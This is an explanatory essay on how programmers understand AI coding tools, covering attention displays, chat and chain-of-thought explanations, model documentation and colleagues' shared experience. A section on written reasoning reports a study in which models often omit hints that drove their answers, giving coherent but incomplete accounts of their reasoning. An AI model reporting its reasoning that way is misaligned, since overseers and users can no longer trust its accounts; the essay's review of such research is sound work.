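The attention mock-up was meant to answer Why questions. A user could select part of the generated code, which turned red, and see in yellow the earlier tokens that had supposedly influenced it. Stronger yellow meant a higher attention weight. When a model produces a token, it weights the earlier tokens and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. The shading in the translation mock-up came from the real model's weights.

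Workshop participants generally liked the attention display. P42 said, "It's what trains me as the user to use the AI better." P63 imagined finding a problem in the output, tracing it to part of the input and changing that part. Others wanted to select whole lines or functions and see a written explanation alongside the colors. P63 also thought the display might be more useful to the model's developers, who could compare it with users' corrections.

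P63's plan assumes that changing a highlighted word will change the result. Researchers had been arguing about that assumption since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. Working mainly with recurrent networks that classified text or answered questions, they found that attention weights often did not match other measures of which words mattered. They could also substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for it.

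Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately from the rest of the model, which had been trained with the original ones. They also argued that an explanation can be plausible and useful even if others are possible.

For a programmer deciding what to rewrite, Jain and Wallace's objection matters more, because a plausible explanation of the output is little help if editing the highlighted words has no effect. Attention displays may still suggest what to try, but changing the comment and regenerating the code is a more direct test.

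### Asking for an explanation in words

Participants had asked for verbal explanations with both mock-ups, and chat soon made these easy to provide. In *The Programmer's Assistant* (2023), Ross, Martinez and colleagues, including Muller, Houde and Weisz, tested an IBM prototype that placed a chat window beside a code editor. The study's 42 participants could select code and ask about it, much as P71 had imagined.

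One participant, P9, asked what a function did, whether the assistant's test for it was good, and why. The function computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The assistant correctly replied that the test covered equal numbers and cases where either number was larger, but none of the four examples included zero. So an accurate justification can still omit a case that a careful reviewer would ask about.

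Most participants never asked for such explanations, and some accepted answers that were clearly wrong. The researchers had tried to prevent this by instructing the assistant to sound humble, with phrases such as "I think". But this wording did not depend on the model's token probabilities, so users could not use it to judge which answers deserved more suspicion.

For *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026), Catalan, Dizon and colleagues collected 36 survey responses about coding agents' chain-of-thought messages, 26 from a large technology company and ten from students. They also interviewed four of the respondents. Respondents valued the messages mainly when the agent made a mistake. One engineer found them a nuisance when the output was correct but important when it contained errors. Another had scanned the reasoning to find out why an agent had produced no answer.

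Many respondents skipped the messages because they were long, repetitive or full of unfamiliar terms. Two described the agent as going about its own business or "talking to itself". A deployment and infrastructure engineer avoided the jargon by asking for an explanation suited to that job. Catalan and colleagues propose showing a short summary first, with details on demand, and linking each step of the reasoning to the code it produced. The links would resemble the 2022 attention mock-up, with sentences instead of color-coded tokens.

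Reading the reasoning only after an error makes sense for a busy programmer, but it can't help with errors nobody notices. The study asked people for their opinions and didn't measure whether reading the messages helped them find bugs, so calling the messages "indispensable" is too strong.

### Does the written reasoning match the model's?

A chain-of-thought message is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Catalan and colleagues cite Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who found that faithfulness varied with the task and model size, and Fazl Barez and colleagues, who found that written reasoning often differed from the model's internal process.

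A team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not programming tasks, so these rates may not hold for current coding agents. But the experiment shows that a model can give a coherent account of its answer and leave out something that determined it.

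An unfaithful message can still contain true and useful statements about the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a codebase written entirely by AI and reports that Claude's responses were 91.1% accurate when explaining an existing mechanism and 89.3% when diagnosing the cause of a problem, but only 79.4% when proposing a design fix. Overall, about one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. A programmer can check statements about the code by reading it or running a test, but an agent's account of why it wrote the code that way is much harder to check.

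## What did engineers want to know about the model's background and their colleagues' use of it?

The other two mock-ups in the 2022 workshops covered what a programmer can't learn from a piece of generated code. One was a documentation page for the model, where participants most often wanted examples. For the other, participants imagined learning from colleagues who used the same tool, and their requests ranged from common errors to whether a person or the AI had written a piece of code.

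### A half-empty table

Model Cards and FactSheets are two formats for documenting AI models. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed Model Cards in 2019 as short reports on what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. IBM's FactSheets draw on manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. The provider writes both kinds of document for people deciding whether and how to use the model.

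It was unclear what such a document should contain for a model that writes code, so Sun and colleagues showed participants a table that named four kinds of facts about the model but left the facts blank, and asked what would help Alex. The table below lists the 12 categories of answers from most to least often mentioned. Six had not appeared in earlier work on AI documentation, and the researchers attributed them to generative AI, to software engineering or to both.

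| Category | What participants wanted to read | New to AI documentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and tutorials | Sample inputs with the resulting code, and advice on writing good inputs | Yes (generative AI) |
| Software engineering capabilities | Whether the model can handle dependencies, data structures or a coding style | Yes (software engineering) |
| Model performance | Accuracy, speed and computing cost, and how they vary with the input | No |
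| Output code quality and utility | Correctness, lint errors and efficiency of the code, and the time it saves | Yes (both) |
| Supported languages and frameworks | What the model can read and write | Yes (software engineering) |
| Data | What the model learned from, with its origin, licenses and privacy policies | No |
| Control | Ways to customize the output or train the model further for new uses | Yes (generative AI) |
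| Deployment requirements and platform | Hardware, software dependencies and compatible code editors | Yes (software engineering) |
| Model explanations | A basic account of how the model works | No |
| Usage rights | License terms and restrictions for the code it writes | No |
| Optimal and poor conditions | When the model does better or worse than expected | No |
| Intended usage | The tasks the model supports | No |

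Most of the six new categories would fit in the manual for any programming library, which shows examples, lists supported languages and explains how to install and configure the software. Participants seem to have thought of the model as a tool they were about to install. A Model Card is mainly meant to help people judge a model, so programmers need a manual as well.

Examples probably came first because they show both what to type and what comes back. The faulty prime-number function would make a good example if the documentation printed it beside its comment so readers could compare the two. But providers have an obvious reason to choose examples that worked. Information about optimal and poor conditions would correct this, but that category came second to last.

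That low position is a weak reason to leave it out. The paper gives no counts, and the four headings already in the table may have influenced what people added. The order also evidently depends on how researchers ask, since questions about how the model works were the third most common kind in the first half of the workshops, but model explanations came only ninth here.

### Accurate models and good code

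A benchmark typically measures accuracy as the share of problems with known answers that a model gets right. Participants wanted these figures, but they also wanted to know about the code itself. For example, the slow prime-checking function and a version that stops at the square root would get the same accuracy score, even though the second runs faster. Readable and unreadable code can also get the same score.

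Engineers need accuracy figures as well as measures of code quality, because a fast and tidy function may solve the wrong problem. They need the accuracy figure to know how often to expect failures, and the quality figures to know how much work remains when the code runs correctly. Some participants also wanted estimates of how much time the tool would save. This would be the hardest figure to document honestly, because it depends on who is programming, how well they know the codebase and how carefully they check the output.

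Published accuracy figures are hard to interpret too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, mostly about their flagship models. Twelve published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that was trained on the test problems may do much worse on a company's private code than its score suggests.

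### Where the training code came from

Participants wanted to know the licenses of the code a model was trained on and the terms on which they could use the code it generated. A provider can answer one question without the other, for example by giving customers broad rights to the output but revealing nothing about the training data. A company might then worry that the model would reproduce code whose license requires anyone who distributes it to publish their own source code.

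Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) heard similar concerns when they interviewed 17 engineers at a large technology company for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*. One engineer wanted a diagram of the tool's whole process, to be sure that its code was "appropriately copyrighted". Another trusted Copilot more after reading that privacy laws applied to it.

Most leading developers still disclose little about training data. On average, the companies in the transparency index earned 31% of the available points for describing how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its properties, such as size and subject matter. Eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned no points for data properties, while IBM earned every point in both areas.

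Companies earn these points for disclosure, so IBM's full marks do not mean its data is better or legally safer. The source questions also cover only the five largest sources of each type, such as public datasets or licensed data. A company could answer them all without telling an engineer whether a particular code repository was included.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, but they point out that IBM's score shows how much a company can disclose if it chooses to. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Those customers may demand more information about licensing, though the index did not test this. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage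 policies.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers kept only nine of the 100 criteria unchanged and made several others stricter, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Training data was also one of the most opaque areas in the 2023 and 2024 editions, which is more telling than the drop. The latest scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, so some companies may have changed their practices since.

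### Who did what, when and why

The fourth mock-up came from *Expanding Explainability*, a 2021 study by Ehsan, Liao, Muller, Weisz and a colleague. They proposed social transparency, which means showing users how other people have used an AI system. Their example is a tool that recommends a sale price and explains which factors it considered. Even if the explanation is accurate, the client may refuse the price because of a budget crisis that isn't in the model's data. A seller who had seen colleagues give discounts for that reason would be better prepared.

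The researchers ran four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies to find out what information to show. Participants drew mock-ups and settled on showing who did what with the AI, when, and why. The researchers built these four elements into a sales scenario and interviewed 29 people about it. Only eight were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare.

Each person played a seller whose AI tool recommended a price of $100. They named their own price and rated their confidence out of ten. The interviewer then showed them how many colleagues had sold at the recommended price, and three past cases. Each case gave the date, a colleague's name, role and picture, whether the colleague had accepted the AI's price, whether the sale had succeeded, and a comment giving the reasons. In one, a director had sold below cost to keep a customer during the pandemic.

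After seeing this, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. One participant said they were more confident in the decision but trusted the AI less.

Colleagues' experience clearly influenced participants, but the study can't show that it improved their decisions, because the scenario had no correct price and there was no comparison group. Participants' prices became much more alike, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. They may have learned something relevant about the market or just followed the director. Some participants raised the danger of groupthink themselves.

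In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue that social transparency suits large language models because people can attach these notes to an output without any access to the model's internals. That is an advantage when companies disclose so little. But they also write that the sales study helped people calibrate their trust, which is too strong, because the researchers would have had to know how good the AI's recommendations were to show that.

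### From one sale to a software project

A note of this kind on the prime-number function might record that a colleague rejected the suggestion last Tuesday because it checked one number instead of counting several. Alex could then learn of the mistake in seconds instead of having to find it by testing.

The 2022 participants commented on much more than single suggestions. Sun and colleagues showed them a picture of Alex among other engineers who all used the AI, and asked what he might want to know about his teammates' use of it. The researchers collected 111 written responses and matched them to five stages of software development.

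| Stage | One thing participants wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Which teammates use the AI often, and which use it well |
| Design | Which errors and pitfalls colleagues have met |
| Implementation | Whether the AI, a colleague or another source wrote a piece of code |
| Testing | How colleagues measured the quality of the AI's code |
| Deployment and maintenance | How to adjust the model's settings to the team's preferences and collect its edits and feedback |

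In the sales study, the information helped a person decide whether to accept one recommendation. Here it could also help a team plan its work or reuse code that a colleague had already obtained with a similar request. However, the researchers chose the stages, and the participants had not taken a real project through them with the AI, so the mapping is a list of places where such information might be useful. Some of the information, such as the AI's effect on team speed, would help a manager decide whether to keep the tool more than it would help a programmer understand it.

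Throughout implementation, participants wanted to know who had written the code, so that they could adjust their expectations and know who was accountable. But a simple authorship label becomes misleading once a programmer has rewritten half the lines.

Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, proposes testing a fuller record of what the AI suggested, why, on what evidence and who approved it. This would suit coding agents, which may change many files before anyone looks. Melo also warns that developers may be blamed for work they had no realistic chance to inspect. A record of approvals could make that worse, because developers sometimes approve agents' code without fully understanding it, and a recorded approval would not show that anyone had checked the code properly.

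### Help for colleagues or data for employers?

There is some evidence that developers learn from one another's experience with these tools. For *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 developers and found that they used experiences shared in online communities to make sense of AI tools and evaluate their suggestions. This supports the IUI study's finding, because these developers were describing something they already did rather than a feature they imagined. But people choose what to post in an online community, whereas a tool at work could record everything they do.

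Wang and the same three colleagues explored that kind of recording in the second part of their 2024 trust study. They showed 12 developers several mock-ups, including a dashboard of the developer's own Copilot use. The dashboard showed the hours of use, the share of suggestions accepted and the kinds accepted most often, and compared acceptance with the tool's confidence.

Several developers thought that figures such as time saved would help them decide how far to trust the tool. Others found the numbers hard to use. One did not want to have to separate correlation from causation, and another said that the figures described Copilot's performance but gave developers nothing they could change. One worried that employers would use the data to evaluate staff, even though the mock-up showed people only their own statistics. Like the 2022 participants, these developers judged the feature from pictures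 without using it.

The worry about evaluation is reasonable. A developer who accepts most suggestions may be doing routine work or not checking them. If managers treated a high acceptance rate as a sign of skill, developers would have a reason to accept more code. Telling engineers which teammates use the AI well carries the same risk. The information would help Alex find someone to ask, but an employer could also use it to decide whom to let go.

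In the sales study, a security analyst warned that social transparency would be harmful in organizations inclined to monitor their staff. Several participants suggested removing names or showing only totals. This would keep much of the benefit, because people ranked what colleagues had done and why well above who did it and when. An anonymous warning about a common error is still useful. But without names, Alex could not ask the colleague for details or consider their experience, and a record of authorship could not show who is accountable.

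Someone also has to write the explanations. A tool can automatically log that a programmer rejected a suggestion, but usually only the programmer knows why, and writing down the reason takes time and mostly benefits other people. A designer of cancer-care systems told Ehsan and colleagues that it was hard to persuade oncologists to give feedback to a system because they had so little time. Programmers may be just as reluctant when they have a deadline.
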